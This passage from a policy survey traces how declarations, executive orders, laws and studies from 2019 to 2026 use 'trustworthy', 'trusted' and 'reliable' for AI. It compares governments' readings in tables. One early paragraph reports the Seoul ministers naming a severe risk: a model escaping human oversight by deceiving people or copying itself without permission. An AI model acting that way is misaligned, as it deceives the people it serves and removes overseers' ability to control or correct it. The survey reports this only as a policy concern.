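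Two months later Korea and the United Kingdom held the second AI summit, in Seoul. The UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024) applies the same three adjectives to the "design, development, deployment, and use" of AI. On that wording, it is people's conduct that should be trustworthy. Ten countries and the EU signed the leaders' text on 21 May, and 27 countries and the EU signed a longer ministerial statement the next day, according to the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). China, which had joined the Bletchley text, signed neither.

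The *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* ("The World and Japan" Database, 2024) describes two abilities that would make a model a severe risk. One is helping people outside governments to make or use chemical or biological weapons. The other is escaping human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The ministers planned to work with companies and researchers to define the thresholds at which such risks become severe, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France.

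### What changed when "safe, secure" came first

The European guidelines of 2019 included safety and resistance to attack in trustworthiness, under one of their seven requirements. Once officials listed "safe" and "secure" separately, it was no longer clear what "trustworthy" added. The General Assembly used the older ethical values to define the whole phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy". The Seoul ministers did nearly the reverse, listing transparency, privacy, accountability and human oversight as principles of "safety and security". This moved four of the seven European requirements out of trustworthiness and left "trustworthy" with little distinct meaning.

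The people at risk changed too. The OECD's principles can help someone refused a loan, because he can ask the bank for its reasons. But someone who has never used a chatbot could die in an epidemic that a terrorist started with a chatbot's help. Her safety depends on the company that built the chatbot and the officials who oversee that company, whether or not she trusts the chatbot, so the institutional reading fits her case better than the attitude reading.

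The OECD had spread responsibility across everyone with an active role in AI, while the Bletchley and Seoul governments concentrated it on a small number of developers. They also focused on risks that are easier to test for. Evaluators can measure how much a model helps a novice with a dangerous laboratory procedure, but they can't measure whether it is "human-centric" in the same way. These tests don't help someone who has been refused a loan, and such problems get less space in the texts on advanced models.

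### The Council of Europe's treaty, 2024

The Council of Europe (2024) opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. In the preamble, the states commit themselves to "fostering trustworthiness of artificial intelligence systems" and recognise a need to promote trust in how people design and use them. A preamble helps judges interpret a treaty but does not usually create duties.

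Article 12, "Reliability", contains the duty closest to trust. Each state must take measures, "as appropriate", to promote the reliability of AI systems and "trust in their outputs". Read on its own, the article would let a government promote trust in an AI system's diagnoses through a publicity campaign, even if the diagnoses were often wrong.

The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024) interprets Article 12 as being about technical standards, testing and compliance schemes that can verify whether a system is trustworthy. It describes the aim as "justified public trust", although the word "justified" does not appear in the article itself. Elsewhere, the report warns that people may place "unjustified trust in machines" and accept results without questioning them.

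The stronger duties do not mention trust. Suppose that a city uses software to help decide who gets housing benefit, and it turns a family down. If the system significantly affects human rights, a state that has joined the treaty must:

- make sure that somebody documents the system and how the city uses it
- make sure that the family can get enough information to contest the decision
- give the family a way to complain to a competent authority
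- have at least one independent body that oversees compliance with the treaty

States must also assess the risks of AI systems, consider whether to ban some uses, and report on their progress within two years of joining. These are the only legally binding duties on states in the international texts from 2021 to 2026.

The treaty has large gaps. It covers public authorities and those who act for them, but each state may choose how to deal with private companies. It excludes national defence, and states need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. Each state also decides which systems affect human rights "significantly". States that disagree about the treaty must negotiate. People affected by an AI system would have to rely on their own country's courts and regulators.

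The treaty takes effect only after five signatories have ratified it, including three members of the Council of Europe. *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that its principles, including reliability, could also guide the development of human rights standards. If judges followed that suggestion, Article 12 might matter more than its cautious wording implies.

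### Paris, Kananaskis and New Delhi

The Seoul ministers had wanted proposals on danger thresholds in time for the Paris summit of February 2025. The governments' statement in Paris contained no thresholds, but it gave a longer list of qualities for AI, which was to be open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy. China signed the statement, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not.

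At Kananaskis in Canada that June, the G7 leaders wrote about AI chiefly as a source of prosperity. They wanted companies and governments to adopt secure, responsible and trustworthy AI, and they planned to help smaller firms use it. AI and other digital subjects had become central to the group's work by then. Digital commitments made up 47 per cent of all commitments in the leaders' declarations there, according to *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026).

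The governments that met in New Delhi in February 2026 also kept the word "trustworthy" in their declaration, alongside "secure". The United States, which had not signed the Paris statement, signed this one. The declaration's commitments were voluntary, and like the Paris statement it gave no criteria for judging whether AI is trustworthy.

### Évian: who can be trusted with the models

The G7 leaders met at Évian, France, from 15 to 17 June 2026 and adopted nine statements, on subjects from Ukraine to cancer. None was about AI as such. The *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* has one paragraph on frontier models, in which the leaders asked finance ministers and central bankers to discuss the opportunities and risks, and a group of cybersecurity experts to share information. Neither "trustworthy" nor "trusted partners" appears in the statement.

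The "trusted partners" scheme for access to American models came up at a working lunch with the heads of AI companies. The National reported that the Europeans hoped Washington would give them that status. It cited a Reuters report that the partners could be companies as well as countries. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, argued that Europeans and Americans already "use each other's trusted technology".

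Earlier texts were about whether people could trust an AI system or the company behind it, but under the scheme discussed at Évian, the US government would decide whether it could trust the people who wanted to use the system.

A country that lost the status would have no obvious remedy. Bitter says the other G7 members want both to cooperate with the United States and to depend on it less, and he points out that the arrangement leaves out China.

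In *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron, President of the Republic* (2026), Macron described the same discussion in terms of democracies. To keep frontier models away from "authoritarian regimes" and people who might threaten security, he proposed a platform where democracies would agree on common standards. He expected ministers to finish the work in September.

### The Paris Declaration of November 2026

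On 9 November 2026 the leaders of nine countries and the heads of nine companies signed a declaration on frontier AI in Paris. The countries were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The companies included Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral AI. The United States, China, Germany and Italy did not sign. Neither did Google or Meta, although both had sent executives to Évian.

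In the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories want advanced AI to be "safe, secure, useful, and widely available to all", and they expect progress to come from adopting "reliable AI systems". They do not use "trustworthy". They use "trust" only once, when they promise to follow rigorous safety standards under the oversight of national authorities, with independent outside evaluation, "in order to foster the necessary trust among all stakeholders".

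"Reliable" is a more modest word than "trustworthy" because it implies no duties. The signatories use "trust" only for what should follow once outsiders have checked the companies' work, which is close to O'Neill's advice to aim for trust in the trustworthy. They still expect that trust to lead to wider adoption.

Several of the commitments could be checked:

- The signatories will publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format.
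- Developers will disclose what their models can do, their limitations and their known risks.
- Developers will build in ways to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use.
- Policymakers will offer confidential channels for employees and others who want to report serious risks.

The third of these fills a gap in the OECD's 2024 revision, which made nobody responsible for being able to stop a dangerous system.

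Other commitments are weaker than they look. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate" and in line with "existing practices and arrangements", so a company could argue that it already does enough. The commitment to comply strictly with national safety standards has little effect in a country that has none. The signatories set no deadlines and appointed nobody to check compliance.

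The signatories also left out much of what "trustworthy" used to cover, including human rights, discrimination and privacy. The text does not cover a man refused a loan by his bank's software unless that software causes damage on a very large scale.

### The texts side by side

| Date | Text | Adjectives or related words | What they describe | Duties that someone could check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
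| November 2021 | UNESCO Recommendation | Trustworthiness, integrity | Mainly the life cycle of AI systems | Impact assessments, reasons for decisions, no social scoring or mass surveillance |
| October 2023 | Hiroshima code | Safe, secure, trustworthy | AI and advanced AI systems | Transparency reports, outside testing, marking of AI content |
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | Safe, human-centric, trustworthy, responsible | AI and how people develop and use it | None beyond meeting again |
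| March 2024 | UN General Assembly resolution | Safe, secure, trustworthy | Civilian AI systems | Stop using systems that cannot comply with human rights law |
| 21 May 2024 | Seoul Declaration | Safe, secure, trustworthy | Design, development, deployment and use of AI | None |
| 22 May 2024 | Seoul Ministerial Statement | Safe, secure, trustworthy | AI and how people develop and use it | Proposals on risk thresholds before the next summit |
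| September 2024 | Council of Europe convention | Trustworthiness, reliability, trust | AI systems and their outputs | Documentation, complaints, independent oversight and reports, all binding on states that join |
| February 2025 | Paris summit statement | Open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure, trustworthy | AI | None for "trustworthy" |
| June 2025 | G7 statement at Kananaskis | Secure, responsible, trustworthy | AI that firms and governments adopt | None for "trustworthy" |
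| February 2026 | New Delhi declaration | Secure, trustworthy | AI | None for "trustworthy" |
| June 2026 | G7 growth statement at Évian | None | Frontier AI models | Talks between ministers, central bankers and cybersecurity experts |
| November 2026 | Paris Declaration | Safe, secure, useful, widely available; reliable | Advanced AI; AI systems | Published evaluations, disclosure of risks, means of shutting models down, channels for whistleblowers |

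### Has "reliable" replaced "trustworthy"?

The last two rows are only thin evidence that governments are giving up the word "trustworthy". The Évian statement was about the world economy and had a single paragraph on AI, so the word's absence from that paragraph proves little. The phrase "trusted partners" comes from press reports and diplomats and is not in the statement. The Paris signatories used "reliable" only once, and they described their work as building on the Hiroshima process, whose code promotes "trustworthy" AI.

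The word "reliable" was not new either. The General Assembly included it in its definition in 2024, and the Council of Europe made "reliability" the heading of Article 12 of its treaty. The older wording also remained in recent texts. The New Delhi governments used it nine months before the Paris Declaration. The European Commission (2025) still wrote of promoting the "uptake of trustworthy AI" when it proposed that the EU conclude the Council of Europe's treaty. The EU did not sign in Paris, and its officials have a particular reason to keep the phrase because they have based a law on it.

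The evidence better supports a narrower claim, that developers and some governments have moved towards joint texts on frontier models. In 2023 the G7 asked developers to let outsiders test their systems. In 2024 companies made their safety commitments at Seoul in a document separate from the governments' declaration. By November 2026 nine developers and nine governments had signed the same document, agreeing that trust should come after independent evaluation. The nine governments are a small group, and only four belong to the G7.

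## National strategies and laws

Governments that sign declarations can also use their agencies and laws to give "trustworthy" a meaning that somebody has to act on. The United States introduced the 2024 UN resolution, and at home its officials have used the word in several senses, sometimes in a single document. Stix warned in 2022 that the phrase could lose its content as governments borrowed it without the European requirements, but some American texts contain requirements of their own.

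### The American orders of 2019 and 2020

Most of these texts are *executive orders*, in which the president instructs federal agencies. Agencies have to obey them, but a president can use one to command private companies only if a statute already gives the government that power. The next president can revoke an order by signing another.

President Donald Trump signed his first order on AI, *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2019), on 11 February 2019, eight weeks after the European experts published their draft. One of its five principles was to "foster public trust and confidence in AI technologies" so that Americans could realise the technologies' full potential. Trust here is a public attitude, valued because it encourages people to adopt AI. Later in the order, Trump applied the word "trustworthy" to the systems themselves when he told the National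 Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal body for measurement and technical standards, to plan standards for "reliable, robust, and trustworthy systems that use AI technologies".

Trump also wanted the White House budget office to publish its draft guidance on AI regulation for comment, "to help ensure public trust". A chance to object might make people trust the guidance more, but that is separate from how well any AI system works. He did not define trust or trustworthiness, and his definition of AI, which covered "the full extent of Federal investments in AI", did not clarify either term.

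In December 2020, shortly before leaving office, Trump signed a second order, the White House's *Promoting the Use of Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Government* (2020). The word "trustworthy" is in the title and nowhere else. The text refers repeatedly to "public trust", on which it expects the adoption of AI to depend. Agencies "shall adhere" to nine principles when they design, buy or use AI:

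- *Lawful and respectful of the nation's values*: the use complies with the Constitution and other law, including on privacy and civil rights.
- *Purposeful and performance-driven*: the benefits significantly outweigh the risks, and the agency can assess and manage those risks.
- *Accurate, reliable and effective*: the agency uses the system for the kind of task it was built for.
- *Safe, secure and resilient*: the system withstands manipulation and attack.
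- *Understandable*: experts, users and others can understand how it works and what it produces, "as appropriate".
- *Responsible and traceable*: people have defined roles and keep records.
- *Regularly monitored*: the agency tests the system against these principles and can switch it off.
- *Transparent*: the agency gives Congress and the public relevant information, "to the extent practicable".
- *Accountable*: the agency audits its own safeguards and trains its staff.

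Nearly every sentence under the headings assigns a task to an agency, even though the headings themselves sound like properties of software. "Trustworthy" therefore mainly describes the agencies, which are meant to earn public trust through their conduct.

The order also required each agency to list its uses of AI every year and publish the list. Within 120 days of finishing a list, the agency had to plan how to fix or retire any system that broke the principles, which agencies did with mixed results. An official of the same agency approved each plan, and the agency only had to "strive" to carry it out within 180 days, as far as its resources allowed.

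Trump's order exempted the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and national security systems, which had their own principles. He wrote that those principles would make these exempt uses of AI "worthy of" the American people's trust. That phrase is the closest the order's text comes to the word "trustworthy" in its title.

Nobody outside the government could enforce the order. Like the 2019 order, it ends with a clause denying that it creates any right "enforceable at law or in equity". If an agency's software misjudged a woman's disability claim, she could rely on the Constitution or on privacy law but not on the nine principles. Congress later added a requirement, found in a note in the U.S. Code, but it only obliges the budget office to "consider" the principles when it writes guidance on AI for agencies.

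### NIST's seven characteristics

Congress put the word "trustworthy" into law at the start of 2021. A section of the U.S. Code told NIST to develop, within two years, a framework for managing the risks of "trustworthy artificial intelligence systems", which companies could choose whether to use. The framework had to include common definitions for "aspects of trustworthiness" such as safety, privacy, fairness and explainability, and ways of assessing how trustworthy a system is. The law therefore treats trustworthiness as a property of the AI system.

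The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework on 26 January 2023. The chapter *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) defines seven characteristics of trustworthy AI and takes several of the definitions from international standards.

| Characteristic | What NIST means by it | Could an outsider test it? |
|---|---|---|
| Valid and reliable | Evidence shows that the system meets the requirements of its intended use and keeps working under given conditions | Yes, with good test data |
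| Safe | Under defined conditions it does not endanger life, health, property or the environment | Partly, since tests can miss rare accidents |
| Secure and resilient | It resists attack and unauthorised access, and copes with unexpected events or fails gracefully | Partly, by attacking it |
| Accountable and transparent | People who deal with the system can get information about it and its outputs, and organisations have structures for reducing harm | Only by examining the organisation too |
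| Explainable and interpretable | People can find out how the system reached a result and what the result means | Partly, since it depends on who is asking |
| Privacy-enhanced | Its design protects anonymity, confidentiality and people's control over their information | Partly |
| Fair, with harmful bias managed | Its makers and users deal with bias from institutions, from data and from human judgement | Statistical gaps between groups, yes; fairness itself is disputed |

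Five weeks after Stix wrote that only the EU had clearly defined its term, NIST published definitions that were in some ways more exact. NIST and the European experts each chose seven headings, but the lists differ. NIST treats validity and reliability as the basis for the other characteristics, while the European list puts accuracy under robustness. Only the European list has separate headings for human oversight and effects on society.

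NIST's account is less technical than the table suggests. NIST calls trustworthiness "a social concept that ranges across a spectrum" and says it is only as strong as its weakest characteristic. It ties all seven characteristics to how organisations behave and to the decisions of the people who build the systems. People must also decide how to measure each characteristic and what score is good enough.

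NIST's framework leaves organisations to decide how to balance the characteristics of trustworthy AI. Suppose a program reads chest scans very accurately but nobody can explain its results. NIST considers accurate but opaque systems undesirable, but it also accepts that making a system easier to interpret may reduce its accuracy. It says that analysing such trade-offs does not show how to settle them, because that depends on the values at stake. Two hospitals could follow the framework conscientiously, set different thresholds and reach opposite conclusions about the same program. The framework would give them a common vocabulary for discussing the disagreement, but neither could use it to prove the other wrong.

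### "Safe, secure, and trustworthy", 2023 to 2025

President Joe Biden's order of 30 October 2023, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2023), defined 33 terms but not "trustworthy". Biden used the word mostly to describe AI systems, and he told NIST to write guidelines for assessing the "safety, security, and trustworthiness" of powerful models. In a passage on discrimination, he reversed the sequence in Trump's 2019 text by saying that government would first hold developers and users of AI to account, and "only then" could Americans trust AI to advance civil rights.

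The order's strongest provision, under the heading "Ensuring Safe and Reliable AI", directed the Commerce Department to require reports from companies developing *dual-use foundation models*. These are large general models that could seriously threaten security or public health, for example by helping an amateur make a biological weapon. The companies would have to disclose their training plans, their protections against model theft, and their red-teaming results. Until the department set its own criteria, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, or 10²³ if the training data was mainly biological.

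The Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents powers over industry for national defence, allowed Biden to impose this on private companies. The only binding duty on the developers therefore concerned national security, and the text behind it refers to "safe, reliable, and effective" AI but does not use the word "trustworthy". The reports would go to the government, so the public would have had to trust officials to read them well.

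NIST's seven characteristics also came close to becoming legally binding. Biden told the Department of Homeland Security to work NIST's framework into safety guidelines for critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems. Officials were then to take steps to make those guidelines, or parts of them, mandatory.

According to a note in the U.S. Code, Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. He could not repeal the statute on his own, so NIST is still legally required to maintain a framework for trustworthy AI.

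### The words of 2025 and 2026

Three days later Trump signed the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), whose stated policy is to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". The word "trustworthy" appears only in the title of the revoked order. Officials were to review actions taken under that order and undo any that obstructed the new policy. The new order calls for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". Like the language it replaced, this phrase describes the systems themselves, and the order includes no test for it.

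The word "dominance" recurs in later texts. In the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), published that December, Trump expected American leadership to bring security and dominance "across many domains". A July 2025 export order, reproduced in Ballotpedia's *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025), calls for other countries to adopt American AI, standards and governance models, partly to strengthen relationships with allies. The order is close to the partner reading, since it concerns whose technology a country uses and says little about whether that technology deserves trust.

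Officials below the president kept the older words. The budget office put "Public Trust" in the title of its April 2025 memorandum on how agencies should use AI, which told them to stop using high-impact systems that did not meet minimum safeguards. NIST kept "trustworthy". According to a note on NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023), the White House told it in July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. None of these is among the framework's seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, although its account of fairness mentions "equity". NIST was still revising the framework in mid-2026. According to its page on the framework, it had started work by April 2026 on guidance called "Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure".

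### The order on access to powerful models, June 2026

In the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), signed on 2 June, Trump returned to the subject of Biden's reports, the most capable models. The process has four steps:

1. The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence and protects government networks, decides through classified tests of hacking ability which models count as "covered frontier models".
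2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is building qualifies.
3. If it does, the developer may give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
4. Government and developer then choose those partners together. They get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The order does not use the word "trustworthy". "Trusted" describes the organisations that receive the model, as in the scheme the G7 leaders discussed at Évian two weeks later. The word "other" suggests that the government counts itself as one of them. A water company might become a trusted partner because officials believe it will not misuse or leak a model that is good at finding security flaws. Its customers would have no say in the choice, and the order gives them no way to find out why officials made it.

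This order covers less than Biden's, and developers can decline to take part. Trump added that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing or approval before release. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a law firm's briefing for clients, calls the arrangement "voluntary in form" but considers the classified benchmarks and the review period substantial new machinery. A developer may find it hard to refuse a government that also buys its products and controls its exports. But this section gives the government no power to forbid anything, so it cannot have forced Anthropic to withdraw its two models later that month.

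### "Super intelligence"

On 29 September 2026 Trump ordered US agencies to replace "AI" and "artificial intelligence" with "SI" and "super intelligence". *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) reports that the order followed a White House summit with technology executives, who signed a separate accord. The science adviser had 60 days to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*). Existing legal definitions remain unchanged (Dickey, *AI by any other name*).

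After Trump rebranded AI as "superintelligence", NIST (2026) invited comments in a bulletin of 9 November on a "Super Intelligence (SI)" report about attacks on "SI systems". *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that other agencies still used "AI" in December, and that "superintelligence" usually refers to a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities. A "trustworthy SI system" in a federal document might therefore be an ordinary program that sorts claims, while an AI company using the same phrase in an essay would be promising far more.

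| Date | American text | What trust or trustworthiness describes | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | First Trump order | Public attitudes, systems and, once, the making of rules | Binds agencies only |
| December 2020 | Order on federal use | Public attitudes, through agencies' conduct | Binds most civilian agencies; no rights for the public |
| January 2021 | Statute on NIST's work | Systems | Binds NIST |
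| January 2023 | NIST framework | Systems, but also a "social concept" | Voluntary |
| October 2023 | Biden order | Mostly systems | Bound agencies and, through the 1950 act, let them demand reports from some developers; revoked in January 2025 |
| January 2025 | Order on "dominance" | Nothing; the word survives only in the revoked order's title | Binds agencies |
| June 2026 | Order on frontier models | Organisations that receive early access | Binds agencies; voluntary for developers |

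### South Korea and Japan

CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, notes that four close allies of the United States understand trustworthy AI differently and often set out their views in documents without legal authority. South Korea, which is not one of the four, passed a law, the Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and the Creation of a Foundation for Trust, in December 2024. It took effect on 22 January 2026.

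The title of South Korea's AI Basic Act refers to establishing a foundation for trust, and the act tries to do this mostly by giving duties to companies. Operators of "high-impact" AI, such as systems for medical care, hiring or lending, must take measures to secure its safety and reliability. These include managing risks, planning how to explain results and protect users, putting people in charge of oversight and keeping records.

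In the same sentence, trustworthiness can also be read as a property of the AI system. The Korean word for "reliability" there is formed from the word for trust, and translators also render it as "trustworthiness". The act supports schemes for testing and certifying AI systems for this quality.

Companies must also tell users in advance that a product uses generative or high-impact AI, or risk a fine of up to 30 million won (about 20,000 US dollars), which is small for a large developer. The ministry in charge promised not to impose fines for at least the first year, so for now the main pressure on companies comes from official guidance.

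In May 2025, Japan's parliament passed an AI act whose formal title describes its purpose as promoting research, development and use. The act requires the national government to draw up a basic plan. The cabinet adopted the first plan that December and, in its subtitle, promised Japan's revival through "trustworthy AI" (*shinrai dekiru AI*, literally "AI that one can trust").

Japan's cabinet mainly treated trust as a public attitude that encourages people to adopt AI. It was worried that Japanese people and firms used AI less than those elsewhere. It wanted Japan to be the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI, and set targets for use. It also treated trustworthiness as a property of AI systems, planning to make them more reliable, including through evaluation, as a means to wider use.

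Under Japan's act, ministers can investigate cases in which AI has infringed people's rights, and can give companies guidance and advice. The act contains no fines. A company that ignored the advice would risk its reputation, and other Japanese laws, such as those on copyright and personal data, would still apply to it.

### China

Chinese officials tend to pair trustworthiness with control. In September 2021 an expert committee under the Ministry of Science and Technology published ethical norms for AI, one of which is to ensure that AI is "controllable and trustworthy" (*kekong kexin*). The explanation of this norm covers only control, with provisions that people should be free to refuse an AI service, leave it at any time and shut the system down, so that AI always remains under human control.

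The Chinese committee treats trustworthiness mainly as a property of the system, but it emphasizes a different property from the American and European lists. It begins with whether a person can stop the system, while NIST begins with whether the system does its job. The European experts also put human oversight first, but as one of seven requirements.

Translation hides some of the differences between countries. *Kexin* can mean "trustworthy", "trusted" or "credible", so an English reader may not be able to tell whether a Chinese text means that something deserves trust or only that people trust it. *Anquan* means both "safe" and "secure". The Chinese title of the UN's 2024 resolution uses *anquan*, *kekao* ("reliable") and *zhide xinlai* ("worth trusting") for "safe, secure and trustworthy". In Chinese industrial policy, "secure and controllable" often refers to technology that does not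 depend on foreign suppliers. This is close to using "trusted" to mean "supplied by a trusted partner", with China itself as the only fully trusted partner.

China's rules on generative AI are law, unlike the ethical norms. Since August 2023, providers whose public services could influence opinion or mobilise people have had to undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms with the authorities. Regulators can order a provider to suspend its service. The rules require output to be accurate and reliable and also to uphold "core socialist values", so a correct answer about Chinese history could still break them, and approval of a service doesn't guarantee that its answers are true.

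### India, the United Kingdom and Canada

India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology published AI governance guidelines in November 2025. The first of their seven principles is "Trust is the Foundation", because the ministry believes people will not adopt AI on a large scale without trust. Trust here is primarily an attitude people have towards AI. The ministry says people must be able to trust the technology, the organisations that build it, the bodies that supervise it, and users to behave responsibly. Most governments leave out the last item, which gives users duties of their own.

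The guidelines are advisory, and the ministry decided that India did not need a separate AI law for the time being. In February 2026 the government amended its enforceable rules for online platforms to require labels on AI-generated content. A platform that ignores the rules can lose its legal protection from liability for what its users post. The labeling requirement does not cover decisions software makes about people, such as refusing a loan.

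British officials have paid particular attention to the difference between trust and trustworthiness. In 2021 the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government advisory body, published a plan for *AI assurance*, meaning services such as audits, tests and certificates that give buyers evidence about a system. The plan distinguished two problems for an organisation: getting good information about whether its system deserves trust, and communicating that information to people who cannot check it themselves. The aim was "justified trust", a phrase that fits O'Neill's advice and the government has kept using.

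On this account, trustworthy AI is mainly a matter of public attitudes, but public trust is the goal only when the evidence supports it. Whether the evidence justifies trust depends on the quality of the assurance. If a developer pays its own auditor, as companies do in accounting, the auditor has a reason to be lenient. In September 2025 the government set out plans to improve the quality of outside assurance, relying largely on voluntary professional standards. No general law requires a developer to buy assurance or publish an unfavourable result. The government's 2023 principles for regulators, which include safety, fairness and ways to contest decisions, have no statutory force either, though regulators can apply them when using their existing powers.

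Canada's federal government usually says "responsible" where others say "trustworthy", and its main text is about its own conduct. Under the 2019 Directive on Automated Decision-Making, a department that wants software to help decide immigration applications, for example, must first complete an impact assessment and publish the result. The assessment assigns the system one of four impact levels, and at the two highest a person must make the final decision. The department must also give applicants an explanation and tell them how to challenge a refusal. This is almost purely the institutional reading, since the directive aims to lower risk and improve decisions and does not depend on how applicants feel about the software.

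Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making binds federal departments as internal policy, and the Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that manages the government's administration, can act against those that break it. An applicant cannot sue under the directive but can still ask a court to review an unfair decision. For private companies, Canada has had mainly a voluntary 2023 code on generative AI. A bill that would have regulated high-impact systems in business lapsed in January 2025, when the prime minister ended the parliamentary session.

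### The countries compared

| Country | Main text | Reading that dominates | Other readings mixed in | A provision and who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Executive orders; NIST framework | System reading at NIST; partner reading in the June 2026 order | Attitude reading in 2019 and 2020; institutional reading in the 2020 principles | Early access to frontier models: nobody can enforce it, because developers choose whether to take part |
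| South Korea | Framework Act, in force January 2026 | Institutional | System reading, in testing and certification | Telling users about AI: the ministry can fine companies, but promised not to at first |
| Japan | AI act and basic plan, 2025 | Attitude | System reading, in evaluation | Guidance to companies after harm: ministers can give it but cannot fine anyone who ignores it |
| China | Ethical norms, 2021; generative AI rules, 2023 | System, with control as the main property | Partner reading, in "secure and controllable" technology | Security assessment and registration: regulators can suspend a service |
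| India | Governance guidelines, 2025 | Attitude | System and institutional readings, plus trust in users | The guidelines themselves: nobody; labels on AI content come under separate, binding platform rules |
| United Kingdom | Assurance policy, from 2021 | Attitude, where evidence justifies it | Institutional reading, in the work of auditors | Outside assurance: nobody can compel a developer to buy it |
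| Canada | Directive on Automated Decision-Making, 2019 | Institutional | Very little | Published impact assessments: the Treasury Board can act against departments |

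## Studies that count and compare the wording

A reader who compares national texts one at a time can usually find a passage to support whatever pattern she expects. Several researchers have tried to avoid this by counting words or sorting passages by theme across large sets of documents. Others have read one or two texts closely and asked what the people who chose the word "trustworthy" gain from it.

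### What five countries agree on

Toney-Wails, Curlee and Probasco (2024), in *Trust Issues*, compared ten national documents from Australia, Canada, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The documents ranged from voluntary principles to binding rules and included Trump's December 2020 order and Canada's directive on automated decisions. The researchers drew 19 themes from the documents and marked every passage that touched on any of them.

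Six terms appeared consistently in all five countries' texts, but themes such as accessibility, inclusivity and human rights did not. The countries often meant different things by the six terms.

| Shared term | What the five countries have in common | Where they differ |
|---|---|---|
| Accountability | People must answer for harm that AI causes | Only Canada and the UK say which official is responsible when an agency uses AI |
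| Explainability | Somebody should be able to understand the system or its results | All but Japan expect an explanation for the people affected; only the UK mentions children and other vulnerable groups |
| Fairness | AI should treat people fairly | Canada relies on its legal idea of an impartial hearing and does not discuss discrimination, as the other four do |
| Privacy | Existing data protection rules apply | Only the US mentions intellectual property under this heading |
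| Security | Organisations should assess and manage risks | Only Australia, the UK and the US ask for protection against attacks |
| Transparency | People should know when AI is making decisions about them | Canada exempts systems whose effects are brief and reversible |

All five countries had already adhered to the OECD's Recommendation, which makes their agreement less impressive. The researchers wanted to inform American diplomacy, so they considered only close allies of the United States. France, Germany and the Netherlands reached the shortlist, but the final five included no EU country.

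The result also depends on the list of 19 themes, which leaves out safety and reliability even though Trump's order has a principle for each. A different list might have produced more or fewer than six shared terms.

Toney-Wails and colleagues conclude that the countries broadly agree and that clearer definitions could overcome their differences. CSET was more worried in an earlier post about the five countries, where it said the differences might be large enough to hinder countries from sharing technology. It called this the "Inigo Montoya Problem", after the swordsman in *The Princess Bride* who doubts that another man's word means what he thinks it means. The ten documents show that the definitions differ, but not whether those differences would ever lead, for example, a Canadian hospital to turn down an American product.

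### The same words in research papers

For the other half of their study, Toney-Wails and colleagues merged six databases into a collection of 184 million documents and used a classifier to pick out 2.3 million papers on AI from 2010 to 2021. They then kept every paper with at least one of 13 terms in its title or abstract, taking most of the terms from NIST's risk framework and adding "trust". This left 322,209 papers, about one AI paper in seven.

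In 2021, 14,812 papers mentioned reliability, the most common of the 13 terms. Only 276 mentioned accountability, the least common, although all five governments considered it important. The researchers concluded that officials and scientists were concentrating on different parts of trustworthy AI.

They also read the 50 most cited papers of 2021 for each term, 650 in all. Nearly two thirds of the "bias" papers used the word in a technical sense, for the assumptions or adjustable numbers that a program needs in order to learn, rather than for unfair treatment. About a third of the "reliability" papers were about making something other than AI reliable, such as a tunnel-boring machine, and some of the "security" papers mentioned only food security. The total of 322,209 therefore includes many papers that are not about trustworthy AI.

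Counting is better at showing which words appear together. Reliability and robustness were the most frequent pair, in 4,500 papers, followed by reliability and safety. Only 12 per cent of the papers contained more than one of the terms. Most researchers were working on a single quality, while official texts usually ask for all the qualities together.

For *Understanding AI Trustworthiness*, Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues (2025) searched the two main academic conferences on AI ethics, AIES and FAccT. They found 241 articles from 2018 to 2025 that contained the word "trustworthiness" and kept 43. Many of the others used the word in passing. According to the 2026 version, they also excluded articles that discussed trustworthiness only in theory and offered no way to assess it.

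One study compared the 43 articles with a list of trustworthiness terms from the standards body ISO. Its ranking of the terms is almost the reverse of the ranking for AI research as a whole.

| Term | National documents | AI papers, 2010–2021 | 43 ethics-conference papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Shared by all five countries | Among the five rarest terms | 21 |
| Accountability | Shared by all five | Rarest | 12 |
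| Explainability | Shared by all five | Among the five rarest | 12 |
| Security | Shared by all five | Among the five commonest | 4 |
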